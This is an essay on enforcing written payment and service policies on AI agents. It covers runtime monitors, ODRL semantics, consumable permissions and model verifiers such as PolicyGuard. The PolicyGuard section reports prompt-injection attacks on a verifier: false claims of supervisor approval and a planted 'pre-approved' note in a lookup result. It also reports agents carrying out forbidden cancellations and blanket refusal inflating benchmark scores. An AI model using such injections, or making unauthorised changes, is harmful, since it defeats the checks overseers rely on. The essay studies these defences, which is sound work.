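Merhout and Inclezan's agent, which schedules hospital nurses, can break a rule but incurs a penalty. The penalty for an understaffed shift is 5 points plus the number of missing nurses, so a shift that needs three nurses but has only one incurs 7 points. The penalty for giving a nurse two days off that aren't consecutive is 3 points. The agent looks for the schedule with the lowest total penalty, and will split a nurse's days off if that keeps a shift staffed.

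This works because the program chooses its schedule by comparing the totals. A language model doesn't choose tool calls that way. The company could write the penalties into the model's instructions, but they would only be more text that influences its output. Joshi and colleagues also mention an extension of AOPL in which an agent may deliberately pick a plan that breaks a rule when the stakes are high. That could be sensible in an emergency, but it wouldn't suit a company that wants a firm limit on payments.

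### Why blocking can't produce an act

A gateway can block the agent's payment, but it can't make the agent act. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) proves a general version of this limit. It considers programs that monitor another program as it runs, have no information about its future, and can only halt it when it is about to break a rule. Such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some "bad thing" must never happen.

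The formal definition looks at the sequence of steps a program takes. Write $\hat{P}(\sigma)$ for "the sequence $\sigma$ obeys the rule". In the notation of Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), the rule is a safety property if, for every sequence $\sigma$,

$$\lnot \hat{P}(\sigma) \;\Rightarrow\; \exists\, \sigma' \preceq \sigma \;\; \forall\, \tau \succeq \sigma' : \lnot \hat{P}(\tau).$$

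Here $\sigma'$ is a finite opening part of $\sigma$, and $\tau$ is any sequence that begins with $\sigma'$. In words, every violation happens at some definite point, and nothing that comes later can repair it. Clause 1 fits, because once the agent has paid 6,200 euros it has broken the limit for good. A halting program can block that step just before it happens.

A program that can only halt the agent can't enforce a rule that the agent must notify the officer "eventually". However long the agent has waited, it could still send the notice, so the program can never detect a violation. In Schneider's example, a program can make sure that once a customer has paid, a shop does nothing except serve that customer, but it can't make sure that the customer gets served, because the shop can simply stop.

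Adding a one-hour deadline makes the rule a safety property, since after 61 minutes without a notice the violation is permanent. But the gateway still can't enforce it, because the rule is broken by time passing, which no program can prevent. Schneider notes the same problem with a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. If the rule counts program steps instead of seconds, a monitor that halts the program can enforce it. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) describes later work that added this distinction to the theory by separating actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

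The gateway could therefore enforce a version of clause 3 that counts tool calls and requires the agent's next call after a payment to be the notice. The agent would have to send the notice to continue working, but if it had already finished, it could stop without notifying anyone.

Schneider's result covers monitors that can only halt a program. Ligatti and colleagues studied monitors that can also hold back an action or insert one of their own, which they call edit automata. These can enforce some rules that aren't safety properties, such as a rule that a program which does anything must eventually perform an audit. The monitor lets the program continue as if each action had taken effect, but holds the actions back and releases them all once the program performs the audit. If the audit never comes, none of the held actions takes effect.

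To enforce clause 3 this way, the gateway would tell the agent that a payment had gone through, wait for the notice, and then release both. The officer would be notified of every payment, but a supplier might go unpaid while the agent believed it had paid. Ligatti and colleagues also point out that a monitor can't simulate an action whose result depends on an outside system. If the agent needs the bank's confirmation number for its notice, the gateway has to make the payment first.

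Holding actions back can also fail when duties overlap. Suppose the agent pays A, pays B, sends the notice for A, pays C, sends the notice for B, and continues this way indefinitely. Each payment gets its notice, but after the first payment at least one notice is always outstanding. A gateway that waited until every notice had arrived would wait forever. Ligatti and colleagues give a similar example, in which a program closes every file or other resource it opens but always has one open.

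### Getting the notice sent

One answer is to make notifying the officer a condition of the payment, which is how ODRL treats a duty attached to a permission. The gateway can enforce this completely by refusing to pay until the agent has sent the notice. But the officer then hears about payments the agent intends to make, some of which the bank may reject. If the company wants the officer to know which payments were made, it needs a notice sent after payment, and this condition doesn't ensure one.

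Conditions of this kind are common in research on monitoring agents, where they are sometimes called obligations. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) define five obligations, each of which requires an approval or similar step before a risky action. They checked their rules against recorded agent runs from existing benchmarks. Those records contain no timestamps, so the researchers couldn't have tested a one-hour deadline either.

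A program can do more if it sees the agent's plan in advance, because Schneider's result assumes that it doesn't. In *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes a plan in a small formal language before it makes any tool calls. A checker then searches every route through the plan for rule violations. For the invoice agent, the checker could reject any plan in which a route from the payment to the end skips the notice. A monitor blocks forbidden calls while the agent works, and at the end it checks for outstanding duties.

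He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks and counted no violations. One rule required an agent to read a file back after writing it, to confirm the contents. A second model that judged each call separately could block a write, but it couldn't make sure the agent read the file afterwards. This is the closest evidence that agents can meet follow-up duties reliably, but it deserves some caution because He and colleagues counted violations with the same formal rules that Soteria enforces, and corrected and added to those rules while auditing the results.

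Soteria also made some agents complete fewer tasks. Without a guardrail, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of the file and document tasks, but only 11.6% without breaking a rule. With Soteria, it completed 18.6%, all within the rules. The rules in these tests concern the order of steps, not clock time. In its usual mode, Soteria lets the agent depart from the plan. If the invoice agent paid and then stopped, the final check would find that the notice was missing but wouldn't send it.

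A simpler solution for clause 3 is to have ordinary software send the notice. When the bank confirms a payment, the payment system writes a message with the invoice number, payee and amount, and keeps trying to send it until the mail server accepts it. The model therefore can't omit the notice, either by mistake or because someone manipulated it. In the terms of Ligatti and colleagues, the software inserts the missing action. XACML treats an obligation as something the gateway does, which suits this clause better than Rei's treatment of it as the agent's duty.

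This moves the duty from the agent to the company. Somebody has to build and maintain the connection to the mail system and give the payment software permission to use it. The company would still miss the deadline if the mail system were down for more than an hour. The message can contain only information the payment software has, so if the officer also wanted to know why the agent accepted an invoice as genuine, the agent would have to write that part. For a short factual notice these drawbacks are minor, and the company should choose this version. It needs no special policy language, although a company with hundreds of such duties might want one to keep track of them.

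Deadlines and alerts are more useful for duties that ordinary software can't perform, such as explaining an unusual payment in writing. If the agent hasn't produced the explanation after a day, the obligation manager can alert a person, who then writes it or suspends the agent's permission to pay. This requires somebody who will respond to the alerts, and proof beyond the agent's own word that it met the obligation. Joshi and colleagues propose that the recipient's system issue a signed receipt, which the manager stores with the obligation. An auditor could then list every obligation from the past month with its deadline and receipt. Joshi and colleagues haven't settled what should count as proof, and a receipt from a mail server would show only that the message arrived, not that the finance officer read it.

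## The case for prose policies interpreted by a model

Exact tests can cover only part of clause 4, which requires the finance officer's consent for an invoice that "looks irregular". Supporters of prose policies would keep the clause as the company wrote it and have a model apply it to each invoice. Their view is most convincing when a model separate from the agent judges the invoice at the enforcement point, so that a refusal stops the payment.

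Suppose this model receives the invoice, the purchase order, the delivery notes and the past year's correspondence with the supplier. It could notice that a new invoice from Brandt Paper bills for the same forty boxes, delivered on the same morning, as invoice 17. It could also notice a paper supplier charging for consultancy. Nobody has to think of either trick beforehand. Exact tests can be too strict as well. If Brandt Paper moves to another bank, a rule about changed accounts holds its next invoice, whereas a reader could take account of the letter announcing the move. (A fraudster could have written that letter, so the reader needs to be a suspicious one.)

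Clause 4 also means that false alarms take little of the officer's time. The model only has to decide whether the officer should look at an invoice, not whether it is fraudulent. The agent makes at most 15 payments in a working week, so a model that wrongly flagged one invoice in five would give the officer at most three extra checks. Missing an irregular invoice could cost 5,000 euros.

### Fair use and the "judge on a chip"

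An old argument that software can't apply standards of this kind comes from copyright law. In 2003 the computer scientist Edward Felten asked whether a digital rights management system could allow exactly the copying that US law allows. He assumed the system could reliably block or permit each use, and asked only whether it could correctly decide which to do.

Copyright owners can normally forbid copying, but the law makes an exception for fair use. Judges decide which uses are fair case by case, rather than from a list, by weighing four factors: the nature of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of the work the user takes, and the effect on the work's market. The law doesn't specify how to measure or weight these factors, so even a good copyright lawyer can often only estimate the probability that a judge would find a use fair. Lawyers value this vagueness because it lets judges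 respond to unusual circumstances and new technology, though Felten thought computer scientists would see it as a fault.

Felten gave two reasons why nobody could build a "judge on a chip", a system that decides every fair use case correctly. First, the system would lack information about the circumstances. A copy may be fair in a classroom and illegal in a business, and a program inside a media player can't detect which one it is in. Second, applying the fair use test would take artificial intelligence that didn't exist. To estimate a copy's effect on a market, the system would have to reason about that market's economics, which trained people find hard.

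Approximations don't solve the problem, because a system may be unable to tell a backup of a whole film from a pirated copy. It can't stop every illegal copy without blocking backups, or allow every fair copy without letting piracy through, so any practical system makes both kinds of mistake. Felten saw more hope in handling a few cases well than in a general solution.

The objection that machines lack the intelligence to interpret prose policies is much weaker now that models are more capable. A current model can read the four fair use factors and a description of a use, then write a reasoned opinion on whether the use is fair. It can do the same for whether something "looks irregular". Its opinion is still a prediction of what a judge or a finance officer would decide.

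The lack of knowledge is harder to overcome. Models help with circumstances that appear only in text. If a supplier admits in an email to billing twice, a model can use that admission, which an exact rule can't. But a model can't determine whether forty boxes arrived if nobody recorded the delivery. It also has to assess which texts are reliable, since anyone copying a film could type that they were in a classroom.

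### PolicyGuard

Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUARD*, built a judge of this kind for customer-service agents. They focus mainly on cases where the customer and the agent are both honest but the agent skips a step, for example by booking a flight before the customer agrees.

They sorted the 43 requirements in an airline's policy by the information needed to check each one. The tool call alone is enough for 14, such as the limit of five passengers per booking. The other 29 depend on the conversation or on an earlier lookup. That count somewhat overstates the case for a model, because in their catalogue ten of the 29 need only a lookup, such as whether a payment card is in the customer's profile. A policy engine can request such facts from a database. The remaining 19, or 44% of the requirements, depend on what the customer and the agent said to each other.

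Kang and colleagues also prove a limit on any checker that sees only the tool call. Let $A$ be the call and $H$ everything that happened before it. Let $Y$ be 1 if the call complies with the policy and 0 if it doesn't, and let $p$ be the probability that the call complies, given both $H$ and $A$. If the checker gives each call a score $g(A)$ between 0 and 1, its smallest possible average squared error is

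$$\inf_g \mathbb{E}\big[(Y-g(A))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[p(1-p)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(p \mid A)\big].$$

The term $\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who sees everything, and the variance term is the uncertainty added by ignoring the history. Suppose the call "pay Brandt Paper 3,200 euros" is equally likely to follow a proper invoice, where $p$ is 1, or a duplicate, where $p$ is 0. Someone who sees the history makes no errors, but a checker that sees only the call can do no better than a coin toss, and the variance term is 1/4.

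The formula concerns the information a checker receives, not the language of its rules. A Cedar policy also avoids the limit if the gateway supplies a fact such as "the customer agreed". Something has to read the conversation to produce that fact, unless the company changes its process. For example, if customers confirm a booking by clicking a button, ordinary software can record the click.

PolicyGuard intercepts only calls that change a record, such as bookings and cancellations, and lets lookups through. Once per policy, a model drafts a checklist for each tool that makes such changes. When the agent calls one of these tools, a second model, the verifier, receives the call, the full prose policy, the checklist and the conversation so far. The verifier is instructed to trust the results of lookups over the customer's claims. It marks each item as met or not met, then passes or blocks the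 call. If it blocks the call, it sends the agent one to three sentences about what is missing, such as an offer of insurance, and the agent can fix the problem and try again.

The checklist is advisory, and the prose policy sensibly takes precedence over it. Kang and colleagues found that the checklist fully covered only 34 of the 43 requirements and gave one free baggage allowance as three bags instead of four. In a trial without the prose policy, where any unmet item forced a block, GPT 5.4 succeeded in 28.8% of its runs on tasks that required a change to a record. It succeeded in 44.2% when the prose policy was restored as the authority. Removing the conversation had a larger effect. In a version without the checklist, it cut success on those tasks from 26% to zero, because the verifier could no longer tell which changes were legitimate.

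### What the verifier gained and what it cost

The trials used τ²-bench, a public test in which an agent serves a simulated customer under a written policy, with tools for looking up and changing records. *PolicyGuide* (2026) divides the tasks into refusal tasks, where the customer wants something the policy forbids and the agent must refuse, and action tasks, where the agent must make the right change. The airline part has 24 refusal tasks and 26 action tasks. Kang and colleagues ran each task four times and counted it as passed only if the agent succeeded every time. The verifier was always the same model as the agent.

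| Agent | All 50 tasks, without and with PolicyGuard | 24 refusal tasks | 26 action tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46%, 58% | 18, 24 | 5, 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72%, 78% | 23, 24 | 13, 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48%, 60% | 18, 24 | 6, 6 |

Nearly all of the gain came from refusals. An agent could pass the pure refusal tasks by refusing every request, according to OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench*, a leaderboard from a company that sells access to many models. The action tasks test whether PolicyGuard simply made agents refuse more. It didn't make them worse at those tasks, though its effect there wasn't statistically significant either. ToolGuard, a rival system that turns the same policy into fixed program code and has no access to the conversation, cut the number of action tasks Sonnet 4.6 passed from 13 to 5 by blocking legitimate changes. Having the agent review its own calls with the same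 policy and checklist raised GPT 5.4's total from 46% to 50%, a smaller gain than a separate verifier produced.

The verifier once wrongly accepted an agent's claim that a gift card with 200 dollars on it covered the price, and another time it accepted a flight that didn't exist on that date. The airline's booking software rejected both calls using ordinary exact checks. The verifier also blocked a booking change because the customer had written "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment" instead of just "yes". It read the customer's reply more literally than a clerk would, even though reading for purpose was supposed to be the model's advantage. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed that task in all four runs without PolicyGuard and in only one with it.

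A check by GPT 5.4 typically took 7.9 seconds and raised the average task time from 32 to 45 seconds. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the average rose from 68 to 112 seconds. AgenticRei, the rule-based prototype, decides in less than 10 milliseconds. The extra model calls cost between about 0.7 and 1.6 US cents per task. Neither the delay nor the price matters for an agent that makes three payments a day.

Attacks would matter more. Kang and colleagues tested three fixed attacks on the refusal tasks with GPT 5.4. In the first two, the customer claimed that a supervisor had approved the request or that the checks had already been done. In the third, a lookup result contained a planted note that the account was pre-approved. PolicyGuard's score fell from 24 tasks to 21, 23 and 22 respectively, while the agent without it scored 18, 17 and 16. A determined attacker would keep rewording the text until something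 worked. The verifier also reads the same conversation as the agent, so one message can mislead both.

Judges that read a whole conversation after it has ended have done much worse. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran 2,160 τ²-bench conversations, and two people labelled 120 of them. In 11, the agent had changed a record when the policy didn't allow it. In one, it cancelled a reservation it should have left alone, the conversation ended politely, and the judge passed it. The judge passed at least 10 of the 11, even when given the policy document or the full transcript. A stronger model passed 6. When given the policy document, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the conversations in which the agent had acted correctly. The first judge repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time, so asking it again wouldn't have helped much.

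A short program caught all 11 by comparing whether a task required a change with whether one occurred. But it took the expected answer from the benchmark's answer key, and no company has such a key for live customers.

PolicyGuard's question is narrower, covering one pending call and a list of items, which may explain its better results. Eleven cases are also too few to support firm conclusions. But Im also tested checks before each change, and they didn't significantly reduce forbidden changes. In the conversations Im traced, the checks rejected valid requests because the summary they were given left out the order's status and whether the customer had proved their identity.

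### How well agents follow a prose policy on their own

The simplest arrangement puts the prose policy in the agent's instructions and adds no verifier. τ²-bench gives some idea of how well this works. GPT-5.1 led OpenRouter's leaderboard for the airline tasks on 20 November 2026 with 80.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 has the best scores listed on LLM Stats' *Tau2 Retail* (91.9%) and *Tau2 Telecom* (99.3%).

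These figures are hard to compare between testers. LLM Stats lists GPT-5.4 at 98.9% in telecom, whereas Kang and colleagues found that it passed all four runs on only 19.3% of telecom tasks. Their stricter measure can't explain so large a gap on its own. The set-ups must also have differed, so the small telecom gain they report for PolicyGuard (to 20.2%) deserves little weight. OpenRouter notes that changing only the model that plays the customer can shift the scores.

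An agent can also fail a task without breaking the policy, so a score of 80% doesn't mean that it broke the policy in one task out of five. In one of OpenRouter's examples, an agent correctly downgraded five bookings but failed the task because it told the customer the wrong total saving. In a more worrying example, GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, refused a forbidden cancellation in one run and carried it out in another. Im's count of forbidden changes measures violations more directly. They occurred in 11.1% of the conversations without extra checks (19.3% for the airline and 0.8% for the shop).

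Agents still fail often on harder tests. Sierra, the company that maintains the benchmark, has added a banking version in which the agent must find the relevant knowledge itself. The best agent succeeded in about 37% of first attempts in an evaluation that covered Claude Opus 4.7. Outside checks also still help frontier models. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports better results when a formal checker blocked violations by agents that already had the prose policy, with a much larger gain in airline tasks than in retail.

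### How well models reason about rules

An agent can fail a customer-service task for many reasons, so researchers test reasoning about rules separately. *DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks on US federal tax, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law. The model gets the rules and the facts of a case, then either answers directly or writes a program in Prolog, a language for logical rules, to compute the answer.

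The best result on the 35 hardest tax calculations was 44.4%, from OpenAI's o3 writing Prolog, though with so few cases the margin of error runs from about 29% to 60%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the best direct answers, at 41.2%. The gap was much larger on hard baggage cases, where o3 got 90.8% right when it wrote programs and had worked examples to follow, but only 37.8% when it answered directly. On immigration appeals, where officials weigh several criteria at once, the highest score came from a direct answer. The margins are wide there too, but the pattern fits the division this view proposes, in which programs do the arithmetic and a model reading the policy weighs the criteria.

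The newest model in that test was GPT-5.2, and later ones are probably much better, so 44.4% shouldn't be read as the present limit. In PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench*, a different test of US household taxes and benefits, GPT-6 Sol matched the reference answer exactly in 95.0% of cases in September 2026. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because Dou and colleagues chose their hard cases for difficulty.

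Older models also tended to mistake statements for obligations because of their wording, which matters directly for prose policies. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, added words such as "must" and "ought to" to everyday statements that express no real duty. GPT-4o classed 2% of the plain statements as obligations and 98% of the altered ones. People's average rating of how strong the obligation was also rose, but less, from 1.90 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 5, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.10 to 4.90.

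Park and colleagues got similar results with stricter questions, which counters the objection that a sentence with "must" in it does state an obligation, sensible or not. Combining examples with step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect. They tested judgements about sentences, not actions. The risk for the invoice company is that a model might give too much weight to a supplier's note such as "this invoice must be paid today".

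Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that even the best models they tested were inconsistent on simple inferences, such as from "obligatory" to "permitted". The models had particular trouble with negation. Clause 4 combines a negation with an exception ("must not pay ... unless the officer agrees"), so the company should test its judge on that sentence before relying on it.

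An agent can understand a rule and still break it. In OpenRouter's example, GPT-4o mini applied the cancellation rule correctly in one run and broke it in another. A separate judge gives some protection against such lapses, but less if it runs on the same model as the agent, as it did in the main PolicyGuard trials, because the two may share a fault.

### Where the three views part

Hardly anyone would try to write an exact definition of an irregular invoice, or use a model to check whether 6,200 is more than 5,000. The dispute is about the rules between these extremes, and it depends on four points.

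One argument for formal languages is that their rules have a fixed meaning. Supporters of Cedar and Rei expect a rule to give the same answer next year as today, while a model may read "irregular" differently after an update. People also sometimes disagree about what a prose rule means. In *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2026), people relabeled 287 pairs of a policy and a web agent's actions. The new labels matched the old ones in 89.8% of cases, and ambiguous policies caused many of the disagreements. But formal languages have an advantage here only if their own definitions are settled, and ODRL's `timeInterval` shows that they may not be.

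A formal rule must also keep the meaning of the prose it came from to be useful. Kang and colleagues avoid relying on a translation by giving the verifier the prose itself. No checker, whether a policy engine or a model, can act on facts it doesn't have, such as a delivery that nobody recorded. Finally, a limit has to survive years of exceptions, workarounds and pressure from those it restrains. Digital media provides a long record of how rights languages hold up under these conditions, but there is hardly any such record for model judges.

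## Whether a formal rule has one meaning and a computable answer

Writing a rule in a formal language fixes its grammar and vocabulary. The rule has a single meaning only if each construct is also defined exactly, but ODRL's definitions are in English. Even with exact definitions, a program may take too long to work out whether a rule permits an act, or the right decision may depend on what the agent does later. This last problem affects permissions that can be used up, such as the three daily payments in clause 2.

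### Bob and the two printers

Pucella and Weissman (2006), in *A Formal Foundation for ODRL*, give an example from an early version of ODRL. Alice owns two printers, and she and Bob make an agreement that Bob may use Printer One or Bob may use Printer Two. Bob can use at least one of them, but Alice may think that she chooses which, while Bob thinks that he does. The specification didn't settle the question. Its editor, Renato Iannella, told Pucella and Weissman that the developers meant Bob to choose. He couldn't answer some of their other questions because nobody had considered those cases, so Pucella and Weissman made their best guess.

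They then translated the main parts of ODRL into first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and", "or" and "not". In the same style, clause 1 would be

$$\forall x\,\forall i\;\big(x=\text{agent}\,\land\,\text{amount}(i)\le 5000\,\land\,\text{payee}(i)\in\text{Approved}\;\Rightarrow\;\text{Permitted}(x,\text{pay},i)\big).$$

In words, if $x$ is the agent, and invoice $i$ is for at most 5,000 euros and comes from an approved supplier, then $x$ may pay $i$. To answer a request, a program checks whether all the agreements, together with a record of facts such as earlier payments, imply that the act is permitted, and whether they imply that it is forbidden. If they imply only one of these, the program grants or denies the request accordingly. If they imply neither, the act is "unregulated", as paying the 6,200-euro invoice would be.

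If they imply both, the agreements contradict each other. In this logic a contradiction implies every statement, so a conflict over one file makes every request inconsistent, even requests about other files. ODRL has since added a `conflict` setting for such cases.

Deciding whether a permission follows from a set of agreements is NP-hard. A program can always find the answer eventually, but no known method is fast for every set of agreements, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. At least part of the difficulty comes from conditions that are true when some other policy does not hold. Pucella and Weissman show that agreements with such conditions can encode 3-satisfiability, a hard problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of requirements. Their encoding represents each unknown value as a person who may or may not have permission to print.

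The meaning of this condition was also unclear. The policy "if Alice pays five dollars, she may play the film" might fail to hold because paying wouldn't get Alice the permission, or because she has paid and still may not play the film. Pucella and Weissman chose the second reading and expected the developers to revise the construct.

Pucella and Weissman prove that without it, a program can answer any request in time proportional to $|E|\,|A|^8$, where $|E|$ is the length of the record of facts and $|A|$ is the total length of the agreements. Theorists count this as efficient, but the guarantee is weak because doubling the total length of the agreements multiplies the bound by 256. Pucella and Weissman suspected that realistic requests would be easier to answer.

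### Rival definitions of ODRL 2.2

The definitions in ODRL 2.2 are again in English. *Towards a Formal Semantics of the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL 2.2)* (Bonatti, Fornara and Harth, 2025) defines the language's main features mathematically and lists questions that the standard leaves open.

One of these affects the officer's consent in clause 4, which the agent must get before it pays. If the officer approves an irregular invoice in March, that approval might cover only that invoice or every irregular invoice from then on. The standard doesn't specify which reading applies in general, and it gives the author no way to specify one. Bonatti and colleagues' definitions let one fulfilment cover any number of later acts. That suits a website where people register once, but it would leave the invoice company with no real check after the first approval. W3C's note on `obtainConsent` suggests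 case-by-case approval, but the same question arises about payments under a pay-per-play licence.

It can also be unclear who has to perform a duty that several parties share. If the company runs two invoice agents and obliges them to report to the officer, they might have to report jointly, each might have to report separately, or a report from either might be enough. Bonatti and colleagues require the parties to act jointly, whereas *Evaluation and Comparison Semantics for ODRL* (Salas, Pareti and colleagues, 2025), a rival definition from later the same year, requires only one of them to act.

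Salas and colleagues treat the record of what has happened as a database table with one row per event. A policy becomes a query that looks for events that no permission covers, events that a prohibition covers, and obligations that no event fulfils. Each of these is a violation, and ordinary database software can run the query. The definition leaves some inferences open. ODRL classes displaying something as a kind of playing, so a permission to play naturally includes displaying. Salas and colleagues find it debatable whether a ban on playing also bans displaying, and adopt no rule for it.

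W3C's draft on how software should evaluate policies was still written in ordinary language in August 2025, according to Salas and colleagues. It relied mainly on examples, and its section on the report an evaluator should produce was empty.

One of W3C's examples shows how much the choice of definition matters. In it, Billie may play a song and has a duty to pay Sony five euros. The duty has the constraint "Sunday". The middle column below gives W3C's answers, and the last column gives those that follow from Bonatti and colleagues' definitions.

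| What Billie does | W3C's draft | Bonatti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Plays on a Tuesday without paying | Permitted | Denied |
| Plays on a Sunday without paying | Denied | Denied |
| Pays on a Wednesday, plays on a later Sunday | Permitted | Denied |

In W3C's draft, the duty applies only when its constraint is satisfied, so Billie owes nothing on a Tuesday. Bonatti and colleagues follow the wording of the standard, under which a duty is fulfilled only if its constraints are satisfied, so only a Sunday payment counts. They acknowledge that some of the standard's examples seem to assume the other meaning. If the invoice company added "at weekends" to the duty to get the officer's consent, an engine built on W3C's draft would allow weekday payments without consent. An engine built on Bonatti and colleagues' definition would block every payment until the officer had consented on a weekend.

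The standard also doesn't specify how to treat acts that no rule covers. Bonatti and colleagues refuse them and recommend adding a `default` property to ODRL so that policy authors can state their choice. W3C's draft denies a request if no permission covers it, but also describes an optional setting for acts that are neither permitted nor prohibited. This setting is supplied to the evaluator separately from the policy, so the decision on the 6,200-euro invoice could depend on something that the policy's author never sees.

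Some ambiguities affect only a few terms, and a profile can remove them. *Axis-Aligned Semantics for ODRL* (Mustafa, Collarana and colleagues, 2026) describes a library that offers a 3D scan of a manuscript and limits its displayed size to 1,920, 1,080 and 50. These limits are for width, height and depth, but ODRL has only one term, `absoluteSize`, for all three. An engine therefore can't determine whether another library's request for a size of 2,400 conflicts with the offer.

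Mustafa and colleagues replace the term with a separate term for each direction. Their method then returns Conflict or Compatible, or Unknown if only one of the two policies limits a direction. They validated it on 256 test problems with four automated reasoning programs. The invoice company could do something similar for clause 2 by defining a term such as `paymentsToday` in its profile to replace the unclear pair `count` and `timeInterval`.

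Bonatti and colleagues prove that if a gateway and an auditing program are each correct by the same mathematical definition, the auditor will never mark as a violation something the gateway was right to permit. With a shared definition, each program would need only one proof of correctness, and no one would have to compare every gateway with every auditor.

### Permissions that run out

Neither of the 2025 definitions helps much with clause 2. Bonatti and colleagues leave ODRL's `count` to a later paper. Salas and colleagues treat the number of earlier acts as another fact in an event's row, so other software has to count them.

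Clause 2 also does not specify when a day begins. If the count returns to zero at midnight, the agent can make three payments shortly before midnight and three shortly after, moving 30,000 euros out of the account within minutes. Counting the payments in the past 24 hours avoids this. Either rule is easy to compute because the gateway needs only one counter and one comparison.

It gets harder when consumable permissions overlap. Suppose the company replaces clause 2 with two narrower permissions:

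- one payment a day to Brandt Paper or to the haulier
- one payment a day to Brandt Paper or to the electricity company

The agent pays Brandt Paper in the morning, and the gateway has to charge the payment to one of the permissions. If it uses up the permission that includes the haulier, the agent can't pay the haulier that day, and if it uses up the other, the agent can't pay for electricity. The gateway has no information about which bill will arrive in the afternoon.

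Barth and Mitchell (2006), in *Managing Digital Rights using Linear Logic*, studied this problem in licences for digital music players. They first asked how hard it is to decide whether a licence authorises a list of plays when the whole list is known. For the licences that industry used, the problem is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed assignment of plays to rights, but no known method finds a valid one quickly in every case. A restricted version is easy because it reduces to finding the largest flow through a network of pipes with limited capacity. The supplier example is easy in the same way, since each payment uses one unit of one permission.

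Music players also have to choose which right to use as each play happens, so they need what computer scientists call an online algorithm. Barth and Mitchell proved that every online algorithm will sometimes allow plays under one licence but refuse them under a more generous one.

The supplier example shows why, and has the same structure as a two-permission version of the argument in *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026). Suppose the gateway charges Brandt Paper to the permission shared with the haulier, and then has to refuse the haulier. If the company narrows that permission to the haulier alone, the gateway has to charge Brandt Paper to the permission shared with the electricity company, and the haulier gets paid. The narrower policy therefore allows a sequence of payments that the broader one blocked. If the gateway instead charges Brandt Paper to the electricity permission first,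 narrowing that permission to the electricity company alone has the same effect. A gateway could avoid the problem only by refusing payments that a permission plainly covers.

Phones had this fault in practice. The Open Mobile Alliance, whose rights language was based on ODRL, set rules for choosing between licences that cover the same song. *Allocating User Requests to Licenses in the Open Mobile Alliance DRM System* (Triantafyllou, Stefaneas and Frangos, 2011) describes a user with two licences. One allows song A or B to be played once before the end of the month, and the other allows song A or D to be played ten times. The rules prefer a licence with a date limit because it will expire anyway. When the user plays song A, the phone uses up the first licence, and the user can never play song B. Using the second licence instead would have used only one of its ten plays and left song B available.

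Triantafyllou and colleagues propose labelling each licence to show whether it has only one use left and whether it covers several items. The phone would then avoid licences under which a single play would destroy other rights. If every choice would lose some rights, the phone would ask the user. An agent working unattended would then have to wait for a person.

Barth and Mitchell offer two general remedies. One is to allow only "well-behaved" licences, the largest set for which an online algorithm without this fault exists, and to replace any other licence with a well-behaved approximation. The other is to let the player revise which right an earlier play used. For this they use linear logic, in which using a premise consumes it. The second remedy suits payments well, because revising the charge is only bookkeeping. When the haulier's bill arrives, the gateway can move the morning's payment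 to the electricity permission without recovering any money from Brandt Paper.

### How widening a permission can stop an agent's work

Companies change their agents' permissions often, and a change that only adds permissions looks unlikely to interrupt existing work. Shivakumar and colleagues show that it can, with an agent whose task is to delete two objects, A and B, once each. Its policy lists two single-use permissions in this order:

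1. delete B
2. delete A

For each call, the gateway uses the first listed permission that matches and hasn't run out. An administrator then widens permission 1 to "delete A or B". The table shows which permission each call uses.

| Calls | Original policy | Widened policy |
|---|---|---|
| Delete A, then B | A uses permission 2 and B uses permission 1 | A uses permission 1, and the gateway refuses B |
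| Delete A twice | The first call uses permission 2, and the gateway refuses the repeat | The calls use permissions 1 and 2, and both succeed |
| Delete B, then A | B uses permission 1 and A uses permission 2 | B uses permission 1 and A uses permission 2 |

The change blocks a legitimate sequence and allows a forbidden one. Comparing single requests would miss the blocked sequence, because the widened policy can still permit every request that the original could. A test run that happened to delete B first would also succeed.

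Shivakumar and colleagues therefore separate two questions. Write $\text{Adm}(P)$ for the set of call sequences that policy $P$ allows from a fresh start. Changing $P$ to $P'$ preserves legitimate work if

$$\text{Adm}(P)\subseteq\text{Adm}(P').$$

The new policy is safe if $\text{Adm}(P')$ contains no forbidden sequence. A change can pass either test and fail the other. If the administrator had instead added a second "delete A" permission at the end of the list, every old sequence would still work, but the agent could delete A twice.

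Agenra, a policy language and enforcement program, certifies changes that preserve old sequences of calls. Adding a permission at the end of the list always preserves them, because the gateway reaches it only after the earlier permissions have failed to match or have run out, so old sequences use the same permissions as before. Raising a quota or swapping two neighbouring permissions that never match the same call also always preserves them.

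For other changes, a program proposes a pairing between the states of the old counters and the states of the new ones. Lean, a system that checks every step of a proof by computer, then verifies that the starting states form a pair. It also verifies that, from any paired states, the new policy allows every call the old one allows, and that the resulting states also form a pair. If both checks succeed, the new policy allows every sequence of calls that the old one allowed, however long.

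Shivakumar and colleagues tried this on 51 changes that they wrote themselves, including all 24 orderings of a policy with four permissions. Agenra certified all 21 changes that preserved every legitimate sequence and none of the other 30. For each of those 30, the researchers confirmed the loss by replaying a legitimate sequence that no longer worked. Two of the certified changes, however, widened a permission so that it admitted forbidden acts. In a separate test, an agent had to send a report exactly once. Agenra certified an increase in the agent's sending quota from one to two, which let it send the report twice.

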